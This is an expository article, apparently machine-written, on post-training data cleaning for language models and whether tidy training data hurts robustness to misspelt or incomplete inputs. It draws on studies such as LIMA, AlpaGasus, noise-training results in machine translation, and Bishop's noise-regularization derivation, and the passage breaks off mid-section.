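# Clean post-training data and the robustness of deployed language models

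## What gets cleaned in post-training data, and how robustness is measured

Developers train a large language model in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of raw text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but does not reliably do what a user wants. Post-training is all the training after that. Developers train the base model on requests paired with good answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and records of software agents at work, until it behaves like an assistant.

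Most post-training data has few of the spelling mistakes, slang and broken formatting that are common in raw web text, because developers filter it or have another model write it. But people who use deployed models type in a hurry, mix languages and leave things out, and the tools that an agent calls time out or return errors. Whether clean training data makes deployed models brittle depends on what developers clean and which of several measures of robustness one uses.

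### The stages, with one example from each

Published post-training recipes mostly follow the same order. *Tulu 3* (2024), an unusually complete open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, starts by collecting prompts (the text the model receives), then trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, then on preferences, and finally with reinforcement learning.

Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on prompts paired with responses. A pair might be the request "List three causes of the First World War" and a good answer to it. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the answer given the request by minimizing the loss, −log P(answer | request). The recipe for *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and web search, includes a mask that leaves only the assistant's side of a conversation in the loss. With such a mask, a misspelling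 in the user's message is still part of the model's input, but the model isn't trained to produce it.

A preference example has three parts, which *WildTrace* (2026) writes as (q, y⁺, y⁻): a prompt, a preferred answer and a less-preferred one. Another model often judges which answer is better. In the OLMo 2 pipeline described in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), 20 outside models and intermediate versions of OLMo 2 supplied candidate answers, which GPT-4o scored for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average score became the preferred one, and the less-preferred one came from the rest. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, reduces the loss −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]). Here r(y) is the log of the ratio of the probability the model now gives answer y to the probability it gave before this stage, β is a constant, and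 σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as r(y⁺) increases relative to r(y⁻).

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so the training data doesn't need to include them. In the last stage of *Tulu 3*, each example consists of a prompt and an automatic way to check the answer, and the model earns a fixed reward whenever the check finds its answer correct.

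For agents, the unit of post-training data is a tool trajectory, a record of the agent's calls to external tools and what the tools returned. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers synthesize these trajectories. A model playing the agent issues a tool call, reads a simulated result and then answers the user, who may also be played by a model.

### One messy request on its way through

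Suppose a customer of a travel company types "can u move my fligt to tusday, the one to" and presses send too early. A person at a help desk could still look up the customer's bookings and, if there are several, ask which one to move. Judging by published filtering rules, a developer who wanted to train on a log containing this message would probably filter it out.

Many pipelines filter by language. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with a release of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with GPT models. Removing duplicates and overlap with an earlier release left 2.11 million conversations, and keeping only the English ones left 1.02 million. The paper trains user simulators, which are models that play the user so that developers can train or test an assistant. Developers also apply this filter to logs that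 train the assistant itself, as in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). The flight request would pass, but a version half in Spanish might not, because automatic language identification returns a confidence score and developers set a cut-off. In *UPDESH* (2025), a model-written dataset for 13 Indic languages, the cut-off is 0.75.

Developers also filter data with hand-written rules. The *Tulu 3* team removed empty messages and messages containing certain keywords. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a later model family from the same institute, developers reduced the number of image requests and excessive greetings from WildChat, and found by informal inspection that this improved the model's behavior. *WildReward* (2026), which turns WildChat conversations into training data for a reward model, excludes any query that depends on a document the model cannot access and any conversation that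 needs an outside tool. The tool rule would exclude the flight request however it was spelled.

Removing duplicates can shrink a dataset more than one might expect. In the user-simulator project, a filter for frequently repeated seven-word sequences cut the number of English conversations from 1.02 million to about 248,000. In the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models for phones and laptops, the largest reduction came from semantic deduplication, which compares meaning instead of wording. Exact matching would keep the misspelt flight request, since hardly anyone else will have misspelt it the same way. Semantic matching could treat it as a copy of "Please move my flight to Tuesday" and keep only one of the two. This reduces surface diversity, the number of different ways a dataset words the same request.

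The filter most likely to catch the message is the quality score, a number that a judge model or reward model gives to each example. For *LegalOne* (2026), a family of legal models, a judge rated examples from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, fluency among them, and the developers discarded anything with a single score below 7. *FineInstructions* (2026) has a threshold of 4 out of 5, which in practice also removes malformed instructions. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate the prompts of two large open instruction sets for clarity, specificity and structure. It rated more than 80 percent of them "good" or "excellent", and the team then built a new training mix from those two grades alone. "can u move my fligt" would hardly have made it. Two details of that work are worth keeping in mind. When the team tried a Qwen model as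 the judge, it handed out "excellent" far more freely, so how clean a dataset looks depends partly on the judge. And the 14 benchmarks on which they compared the resulting models are standard tests with tidy questions, so nothing in the comparison would have revealed a cost on untidy ones. (They did notice that strict filtering narrowed the range of tasks.)

A developer can replace the log with synthetic data instead of filtering it. In *Magpie* (2024), a model writes the prompts, a second pass grades them, and a similarity check removes the repetitive ones. Data made this way accounts for 39.8 percent of SmolTalk, one of the two sets that Djuhera and colleagues examined. The *Tulu 3* team had models write mathematics, coding and instruction-following prompts from the viewpoint of about 250,000 fictional personas. These make up about 285,000 of the 939,000 prompts in its instruction-tuning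 set. A third option, between filtering and replacing, is to rewrite existing data. Shortly before post-training, the *Olmo 3* developers had GPT-4.1 edit worked mathematics problems for clarity, flow and formatting while preserving the reasoning. The same kind of editing would correct the spelling in the flight request, but the model would have to invent the missing destination.

Reinforcement learning adds a filter for difficulty. The *Rufus-Air* (2026) recipe drops prompts that the model already solves and, in most stages, prompts that it never solves. A request that is cut off is also hard to use in reinforcement learning, because it has no correct outcome to check unless someone writes a checker that accepts a clarifying question.

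Suppose the request survives all this and an agent handles it. The agent looks up the bookings, calls the rebooking tool with a badly formatted date, gets an error, calls again correctly and confirms the change. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping only trajectories that pass a verification check, which this one might. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a finer treatment. A general tool-use trajectory must also reach the right final state, but the developers then exclude failed calls from the loss and leave them in the context. The model learns to recover from the error without learning to make the bad call. For coding agents, the same team removes erroneous, redundant and speculative actions altogether, so the model sees fewer mistakes to recover from during training.

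None of these pipelines produces completely clean data. *Fixing It in Post* rated about 11 percent of its Tulu prompts "poor" or "very poor". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that WildChat supplies 302,406 of the roughly 2.1 million instruction-tuning examples for Olmo 3's assistant model. Experiments therefore compare cleaner data with less clean data.

### Input noise and label noise

"Dirty data" can refer to two different defects. Input noise is a defect in what the model reads, such as a typo, a missing word or a broken tool output, that leaves the right response unchanged. Label noise is a wrong training target, whether a response, a preference or a reward. For example, "Pls move my Lisbon fligt to tusday" has only input noise if it is paired with a response that moves the flight to Tuesday. Training on this pair makes the right action more likely after a misspelt message, which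 is presumably what the travel company wants. If the same request is written without typos but paired with a response that moves the flight to Thursday, the example has only label noise, and training on it makes a wrong action more likely after a clear message. In DPO, label noise means that y⁺ and y⁻ are swapped, so training pushes the model in the opposite direction.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the effects of wrong labels and typos in training data. The researchers fine-tuned three small, older models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, and corrupted 20, 30 or 40 percent of the training examples. Label noise meant a flipped sentiment label, a random answer or an unrelated translation. Typographical noise meant single-character errors in about a tenth of the input words. Qwen2, with half a billion parameters, scored 94.4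 percent on sentiment after clean training, 94.2 percent with typos in 40 percent of the examples, and 57.7 percent with 40 percent of the labels flipped, where random guessing would score 50. Its question-answering score rose from 68.0 to 69.6 with typos and fell to 49.7 with wrong answers. Its translation score changed much less, from 44.8 to 44.5 with typos and 42.7 with wrong references. Llama-2 did slightly better on sentiment with 30 percent of labels flipped than with none, so a difference of a point means little. The typos were also mild. The experiment is good evidence that typos in training data do little harm to ordinary task performance, but it did not test whether they help a model handle misspelt requests.

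Messy prompts and bad answers or labels are separate defects, and evidence about one should not be used to settle questions about the other. The damage from flipped labels is no reason to delete misspelt prompts, nor does the harmlessness of typos justify careless answers. The defects are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Djuhera and colleagues found that poorly written prompts in single-turn data tend to have worse responses. A filter on prompt quality therefore also removes bad answers, which may explain some of its benefit. If so, a developer could get that part of the benefit by keeping the messy prompt and writing a better answer. Tidy prompts also guarantee little about labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined three open preference datasets in which more than 75 percent of prompts rated "good" or "excellent", and found that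 an independent reward model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70 to 80 percent of the pairs.

The original flight request, with its end missing, falls between the definitions. Unlike a typo, a missing destination may change the right response from making the booking to asking a question. This matters for noise injection, the practice of deliberately corrupting inputs or tool outputs during training. Cutting the end off a request but keeping the old response creates label noise, which teaches the model to guess when it should ask for the missing detail.

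### Four measures that can disagree

The clean score is a model's performance on the original test inputs, and the noisy score is its performance on corrupted versions of the same inputs. The robustness gap is the clean score minus the noisy score, in percentage points. The relative drop is the gap divided by the clean score. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), Qwen models scored a little over 50 on the original inputs of a reading-comprehension test and around 45 at a typo rate of 10 percent, a gap of about 5 points and a relative drop of about 10 percent.

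Papers define robustness gaps differently. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports the difference between the clean baseline and the worst result within a group of corruptions. By that measure, typos and spacing changes lower the scores of even the largest models tested by several points. The worst-case drop is at least as large as the average drop over the same corruptions, so these figures are not directly comparable with ordinary gaps.

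The measures can also give conflicting results for the same models. *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (2023) includes three related models: the base model Llama-7B; Alpaca-7B, which adds instruction tuning; and Beaver-7B, which adds preference training. A reward model scored their answers to clean and to heavily misspelt questions. The last two columns are derived from those scores.

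| Model | Clean score | Noisy score | Gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 22.6 | 15.7 | 6.9 | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 37.2 | 27.7 | 9.5 | 26% |
| Beaver-7B | 43.2 | 28.4 | 14.8 | 34% |

Alpaca scores 12 points higher than Llama on noisy inputs. Its gap between clean and noisy scores is wider but its relative drop is smaller, so it could be called more or less robust depending on the measure. The paper uses the rate of decline to measure robustness, which is reasonable as a measure of sensitivity to bad input. But nobody with misspelt questions to answer would choose Llama over Alpaca for its smaller gap. The relative drop also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 20 to every reward would lower Llama's relative drop from 31 to 16 percent without changing the model. Accuracy has a real zero, but it also has a floor at chance level. A model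 that guesses at random on four-option questions scores about 25 percent on both clean and noisy inputs, and so shows no gap.

Someone choosing a model to deploy needs to know the clean and noisy scores and the share of inputs that are messy. Suppose model A scores 80 on clean inputs and 60 on noisy ones, a gap of 20 points, while model B scores 76 and 70, a gap of 6. If a share p of the inputs is messy, deployed accuracy is (1 − p) times the clean score plus p times the noisy score, which is 80 − 20p for A and 76 − 6p for B. B is therefore more accurate once p exceeds 4/14, or about 29 percent. A leads by 78.0 to 75.4 when one message in ten is messy, and B leads by 73 to 70 when half are. In general, the break-even share is the difference in clean scores divided by the difference in gaps, and it exists only when one model leads on clean inputs and the other on noisy ones. The calculation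 also assumes that the test corruptions resemble what users send, which is a large assumption when the test consists of randomly swapped letters.

There are three main views on what post-training data developers should use. The first is that a small set of clean, carefully chosen examples is best, because pretraining has already exposed the model to every kind of mess and post-training only has to show it what a good answer looks like. The second is that models must meet typos, vague requests and failing tools during post-training, because behaviour learnt on tidy inputs does not automatically carry over to messy ones. The third is that diversity matters more than whether the data is tidy or messy, whether that means task diversity (how many different kinds of request the data covers) or surface diversity. One way to test these views is to train one model on tidy requests and a second on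 corrupted versions of the same requests, with the same good answers. If the first view is right, the second model will score no better on noisy inputs. If the second view is right, it will score clearly better, and if the third is right, both models will score lower than a third model whose training set is no larger but more varied.

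## The case for small, clean, carefully chosen training sets

Nobody has to believe that users write tidily in order to hold that a small, clean training set is best. In its strongest form, the argument for this view goes:

1. A base model already has nearly all the knowledge and skill that the finished assistant will use.
2. It can also read bad spelling, because web text is full of it and the model had to predict the next word regardless.
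3. Post-training only settles which manner of responding the model adopts, for example that of a helpful assistant and not that of a forum joker.
4. A few excellent examples are enough to show a manner. Bad examples show the wrong one, and in a small set each of them counts for a lot.
5. A model that learns its manner from tidy prompts keeps both the manner and its tolerance of bad spelling when a prompt is untidy.

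The first four premises could be true of a brittle model. It might know the answer and recognize "fligt", yet stop responding like an assistant because it had only seen assistant responses to neatly written prompts. The claim about robustness therefore depends on the last premise, that what a model learns on tidy prompts carries over to untidy ones. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, supports a similar claim with an analogy to students, who can cope with differently worded exam questions if they have grasped the core ideas from a few good examples. That is plausible for students, but it is not a measurement of language models.

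The premise about spelling isn't entirely certain either, because developers filter pretraining text too. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the quality filter used for GPT-3 and applied it to American high school newspapers. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), the filter favored articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas. The survey also lists large collections whose makers used no such filter, so base models differ in how much untidy text they were trained on.

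### LIMA

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the core of this argument the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, while alignment, the paper's term for post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". To test this, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, without preference training or reinforcement learning.

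Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, the leading model at the time, 58 percent with Google's Bard, and 65 percent with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-generated examples.

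LIMA is famous for its small training set, but the researchers also worked to make it varied. They took 400 questions from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer forums, and adjusted the sampling to spread them more evenly across subjects. They chose 200 wikiHow articles by drawing a category first and then an article within it. They added 150 story premises from Reddit, one example from each of 50 language tasks, and 200 prompts they wrote themselves. They wanted the answers to be much more alike than the prompts. A Stack Exchange answer needed a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and could not be in the first person. They did not filter the prompts for style in a comparable way, and one of the published training examples contains the sentence "I have a great confusion about this."

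Zhou and colleagues then varied the diversity, quality and quantity of the training data for a smaller model, and ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples without the quality and style filters lowered the score by about half a point. Training on 2,000 wikiHow examples, where every prompt is a "how to" question, also lowered the score, although the two sources differ in more than variety. Increasing the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data up to sixteenfold made no difference. These results support using varied prompts as much as using clean data. The filters acted mostly on answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of removing badly written questions.

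### AlpaGasus

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of the response in each of the 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They trained the same base models on the filtered and full sets with the same settings. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the models trained on the filtered set on all four test sets. Three human raters compared the larger pair of models on 160 prompts, and by majority vote the model trained on the filtered set had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses.

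A model trained on 9,000 randomly chosen examples did worse than the one trained on the 9,000 high-scoring examples, so the gain came from the choice of examples rather than the smaller number. Loosening the threshold to 4.0 kept 39,000 examples and removed most of the advantage over the full set. But models trained on only 3,000 or 6,000 of the high-scoring examples did worse than the model trained on all 9,000, so adding good examples still helped. That result doesn't fit easily with LIMA's plateau.

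The filtered models did less well on standard benchmarks than in the judge's comparisons. On three of the four benchmarks that Chen and colleagues ran, they led by less than a point. On the fourth, the broad knowledge exam MMLU, the models trained on the full set scored higher, by 40.9 to 38.8 for the smaller model and 47.9 to 46.1 for the larger. The filter also removed 88 percent of the examples that mentioned a programming language, compared with 82 percent of examples overall, and Chen and colleagues blame this for the model's failure to improve at coding.

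### What a judge model marks down

*ALMA* (2024) describes two kinds of judge that score quality. The first, a reward model, is a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number. Developers often train it on preference data so that the preferred response gets the higher number. The second is an ordinary language model that follows grading instructions and writes a score. Whole-number scores are coarse, so some researchers use the judge's probabilities instead. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) uses G-Eval, which multiplies each possible score by the probability the judge assigns to it and adds up the results. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.7 to a score of 4 and 0.3 to a score of 5, the result is 4.3, although its most likely written score is 4.

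The AlpaGasus instructions asked the judge about the response, and the explanations that Chen and colleagues published discuss the response. Empty and wrong responses scored lowest, but correct ones also lost marks for being short. When the team applied the same filter to the human-written Dolly dataset, the judge described "A legislative body comprised of two separate chambers" as an accurate definition of a bicameral legislature, but gave it 4.0 because it lacked examples. A threshold of 4.5 excludes that example. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that choosing the 1,000 examples with the longest responses beat both LIMA's and AlpaGasus's selection, with GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as judges. Some of what these studies call quality may therefore be length, particularly as LIMA's filters had removed every Stack Exchange answer under 1,200 characters.

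The AlpaGasus instructions don't penalize a misspelt prompt, but other filters could. *LuxIT* (2025), a Luxembourgish instruction dataset, uses GPT-5-mini to grade each instruction and its response together, from 1 to 3 on four criteria. One criterion covers grammar, spelling and phrasing, and the developers discard a pair that scores 1 on any criterion, so a badly spelt request could get a good answer thrown out. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) instructs its judge to treat any non-English text as a grammar error, even where the meaning is right. That judge grades generated answers in an experiment, but a developer who reused its instructions on whole conversations would penalize every conversation in which the user mixes languages.

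In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how 17 reward models judge African American Language, a dialect with its own grammar rather than faulty English. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse response, and translated the prompts and responses into the dialect using rules. The models picked the better response less often in the dialect, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. All 17 also gave the dialect versions lower scores, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03, conventionally about medium to large. A filter that keeps only text scoring above a fixed threshold would therefore tend to discard more of the dialect versions. On human-written text, however, the results were mixed, and several models scored the dialect higher.

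*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the same standard test in 28 ways, including paraphrases and typing errors in 30 percent of words. A reward model trained in the usual way picked the better chat response 93.6 percent of the time on the original test and 78.3 percent across the altered versions. Raw scores also changed a lot.

In both studies, however, the main comparisons changed the responses along with the prompts. One could test whether a filter penalizes the prompt alone by scoring a good response y after a clean prompt, s(x, y), and after a misspelt version of that prompt, s(x̃, y), then counting the pairs that fall below the threshold. This measurement seems to be missing from the literature, although it needs only a judge model and a script that makes typos. Without it, we know that non-standard text affects judges' scores, but not how often a filter discards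 a good response because its prompt is messy.

### Is post-training superficial?

Tests beyond chat cast doubt on the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) compares two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one fine-tuned on LIMA's examples and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The mathematics copy solved 46.5 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics, while the LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent. Yet GPT-4o, comparing the two models' answers using the prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4 percent of cases, although it favoured the more accurate model on questions that need several steps of lookup. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, whereas reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. These results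 weaken the case for small sets, because much of the evidence for them consists of preferences between chat answers, and judges can favour manner over correctness.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated what a base model can gain from changing only its final output layer. That change was enough for safe and non-toxic answers, but the model still fell short of the fully trained one on mathematics and on a test of truthfulness.

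The most developed defence is recent. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the critics exploited vague terms, and put a definition in their place. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target with the model's help:

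C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or changes to the weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a good base model makes the required program short for many hard tasks. The experiments support this. The base models started between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on GSM8K, and a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2 percent. The hypothesis is compatible with more data continuing to improve a model, because it concerns only the program length needed to reach a given score. In reply to the output-layer study, Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that retraining that layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, so its failure on mathematics is weak evidence that the base model lacked the knowledge.

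Their results also make more precise the idea that post-training brings out abilities the base model already has. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. Part of this change may be due to familiarity, because the post-training data included the training problems for the same test.

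This defence preserves the hypothesis, but in a form that supports small, clean datasets less than it might seem to. The length counts only the finished program, not the data used to find it, so finding a tiny program can take a large training set. A task in this framework also includes a distribution of inputs, so misspelt mathematics problems are a different task from clean ones, and the experiments did not estimate their complexity. The claim that a few examples teach a model everything it needs has held up for style and failed for reasoning, and neither side of the dispute has tested whether the learned behaviour persists when the input is badly spelt.

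### Tidy tests

The two original studies, LIMA and AlpaGasus, also didn't corrupt their test prompts. LIMA used 300 prompts, a mix of Reddit titles and questions the team wrote, some of them informal ("My 6yo daughter is super smart"). AlpaGasus took its 730 from four existing test sets. Both studies show that careful selection raises scores on nearly clean prompts, but neither could have detected a robustness gap.

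Defenders of filtering can reasonably reply that if it adds five points to the clean score, users with messy prompts still benefit as long as the gap between clean and messy scores widens by less than five. The Llama and Alpaca figures above support this, since instruction tuning widened the gap but still raised the score on misspelt questions. A way of answering learnt from mostly tidy prompts evidently carries over to misspelt ones, at least in part. But those figures compare a tuned model with an untuned one, so they don't show whether training on messy prompts with equally good answers would have carried over better.

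In the LIMA study, Zhou and colleagues came closest to testing unfamiliar input when they tried the model on longer conversations. The 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and in 6 of 10 conversations the model failed to follow a prompt within three turns. After they added 30 example dialogues, failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent. They take this as further evidence that the ability came from pretraining and needed only a little post-training to bring it out, which seems right. But the ability did not show up reliably until post-training included the kind of input that called for it. If the same is true of misspelt and half-finished requests, adding a few dozen of them with excellent answers might be enough to make a model handle them reliably, and the training set would still be small and carefully chosen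 even though some of its prompts were not clean.

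## The case that models need to see messy inputs in training

A trained model is dependable on inputs like those in its training data, but nothing guarantees how it will behave on others. On this view, post-training a model on tidy requests teaches it to be a good assistant to people who write tidily, but not necessarily to others. LIMA's early failures in longer conversations fit this view.

Two claims about clean post-training data are often confused. The weak claim is that clean data fails to add robustness, so a model tuned on tidy requests scores lower on noisy ones than it would have if some of its training requests had been messy. The strong claim is that clean data removes robustness the base model already had, such as its tolerance for bad spelling. Comparing models tuned on tidy and on corrupted requests tests the weak claim, while testing the strong claim requires comparing a tuned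 model with its own base. If only the weak claim is true, developers need to add messy examples. If the strong claim is true, it might be enough to change the base model less. Alpaca does better than Llama on misspelt questions, which already counts against the crudest version of the strong claim.

### Translation systems that broke on typos

The early evidence comes mostly from machine translation, at a time when developers trained each system from scratch on pairs of sentences. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) corrupted the source text in several ways. "Scrambled" text has the letters of every word in random order, and "keyboard typos" replace one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard. Belinkov and Bisk also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, and used them to replace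 every word that had a recorded misspelling, about 40 percent of words in German. The table gives German-to-English results for a system that builds each word from its letters. Scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled | Keyboard typos | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
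| Scrambled | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Real misspellings | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| All three, mixed | 31.3 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

The weak claim is true for these systems. Training on one kind of noise removed almost all of the damage from that noise, though it usually lowered the clean score by a point or two. But it barely helped with other kinds, and neither kind of artificial noise prepared the system for real misspellings. The 34.6 in the fourth row is also slightly inflated, because the training and test errors came from the same list and the system could memorize some of them.

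In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) found that training on artificial errors partly protected translation systems against real ones. During training, they left 60 percent of words unchanged and divided the rest equally among deleting a letter, inserting one, replacing one and swapping two. When 39 percent of German words contained real misspellings, a system trained on clean text fell from 34.2 to 12.5 BLEU. The noise-trained system scored 23.3, recovering half the loss, compared with about a fifth for Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point in each language and rose slightly for French.

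Most of the improvement came from training on deleted letters. Without deletions, the noise-trained German score dropped from 23.3 to 15.0. Belinkov and Bisk hadn't trained on deletions, although omitted letters made up 32 percent of the roughly 40 real German errors they examined by hand. The artificial noise seems to have helped because it included an error people actually make.

These gains are on text in which a quarter to half of the words are misspelt. When only 2.4 percent of German words had errors, noise training raised the score by 0.2 points, and when 1.6 percent of Czech words did, it lowered the score by 0.1. On Reddit posts, it raised the score by half a point in one direction of translation and lowered it by half a point in the other. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that such posts differ from standard text less in spelling than in new words, abbreviations and emoji. *Improving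 Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) instead imitated errors typical of social media and recovered part of the lost accuracy.

A much larger loss from that period was at least partly due to label noise. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah (2018) doubled a good training set by adding noisy web-crawled sentence pairs, and the neural system lost 9.9 BLEU. Crawled pairs can contain wrong translations as well as untidy source sentences, so this result is weak evidence of how much training on typos hurts a model.

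### Why noise makes a model less sensitive

There is also a mathematical reason to expect noisy training to help. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked it out for networks with numerical inputs. Take a model f with one input x, a target t and the squared loss (f(x) − t)². Each time an example comes up in training, add to x a small random number ξ with mean zero and variance s². Because ξ is small, a Taylor expansion gives

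f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ f′(x) + ½ ξ² f″(x)

where f′ is the slope of the model's output and f″ its curvature. Putting this into the loss and dropping everything beyond ξ² gives

(f(x + ξ) − t)² ≈ (f(x) − t)² + 2ξ (f(x) − t) f′(x) + ξ² f′(x)² + ξ² (f(x) − t) f″(x)

Now average over the noise. The term in ξ disappears because ξ averages zero, and ξ² averages s²:

expected loss ≈ (f(x) − t)² + s² f′(x)² + s² (f(x) − t) f″(x)

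The first term is the clean loss and the second is a penalty on steep slopes. The third, the curvature term, can be negative but is negligible at the optimum. The function with the lowest squared loss outputs, at each x, the average of the targets found there, and small noise shifts that function only by an amount of order s². So even if individual errors are large, f(x) − t averages to something of order s² at each x, which makes the whole term of order s⁴. (Bishop includes an extra factor of one half in this term, which makes no difference because the term drops out.) With many inputs, the squared slope becomes the squared length of the gradient, and the penalty is s²‖∇f(x)‖².

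The result is exact for a straight line f(x) = wx, however large the noise. The loss is (wx + wξ − t)², and its average over ξ is (wx − t)² + s²w². Suppose the right answer is always 2x, x² averages 1 and s² is 0.25. Training on clean inputs gives w = 2. Training on noisy inputs minimizes (w − 2)² + 0.25w², which gives w = 1.6. The noise-trained model responds less to its input, so its expected loss is lower on noisy inputs (0.80 against 1.00) but higher on clean ones (0.16 against zero).

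One could also add the penalty directly to the loss and leave the inputs clean. In the technical report *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop recommended penalties of this general kind for most practical uses.

### Typos are not small numbers

Bishop derived a similar penalty for the cross-entropy loss, a close relative of the one that language models train on, so the result isn't limited to the squared loss. But it relies on a Taylor expansion around the clean input, which assumes that the noise is small, so it doesn't carry over to text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't change by a small amount. A typo replaces one token with others that may have nothing in common with it. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, found that keyboard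 typos raised the number of tokens per English word from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5.

The nearest equivalent for language models adds noise to the vectors that represent the tokens. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did this while tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the Alpaca data, and the model's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a judge model compares answers, rose from 29.8 to 64.7 percent. This large gain was on ordinary prompts and doesn't show how well the model handles misspelt ones.

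For noise that swaps whole words, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, derived a result to take the place of Bishop's. Suppose a model predicts each word b from the word a before it, using counts from the training text. With probability γ, replace each preceding word with a random one, drawn in proportion to its frequency. The pair (a, b) keeps a share 1 − γ of its original count c(a, b). It also gains occurrences, because a fraction γp(a) of the c(b) appearances of b now have a in front of them. Dividing the total by c(a), which the noise leaves unchanged on average, gives

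p_γ(b | a) = (1 − γ) p(b | a) + γ p(b)

The noise-trained model thus mixes its usual prediction with the overall frequency of b and relies less on the preceding word. This is known as smoothing. *Induced Model Matching* (2024) argues that noise in the context amounts to smoothing only in special cases, such as when words are replaced at a constant rate and the replacements are drawn by frequency. Typos don't fit these cases, because a typo depends on the word the writer meant. A good assistant should recover "flight" from "fligt", whereas smoothing would only teach it to rely on the word less. So neither theorem shows that training on typos makes a language model robust to them, and the question has to be tested by experiment.

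### Widening the training range

Another argument comes from robotics and doesn't require the noise to be small. Training a robot in a simulator is inexpensive, but simulated images never quite match what a real camera records. Domain randomization compensates by varying the simulator so widely that real images fall within the range of the training data.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images. They randomized the textures, lights, camera position and number of distracting objects, and did not try to make the images realistic. On real photographs the network located objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot that used two of the trained detectors picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts.

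*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) puts the idea as a formula. An observation o(x, e) depends on something relevant, x, and something irrelevant, e, and training minimizes the loss averaged over both:

E_e E_x [ loss(o(x, e), y) ]

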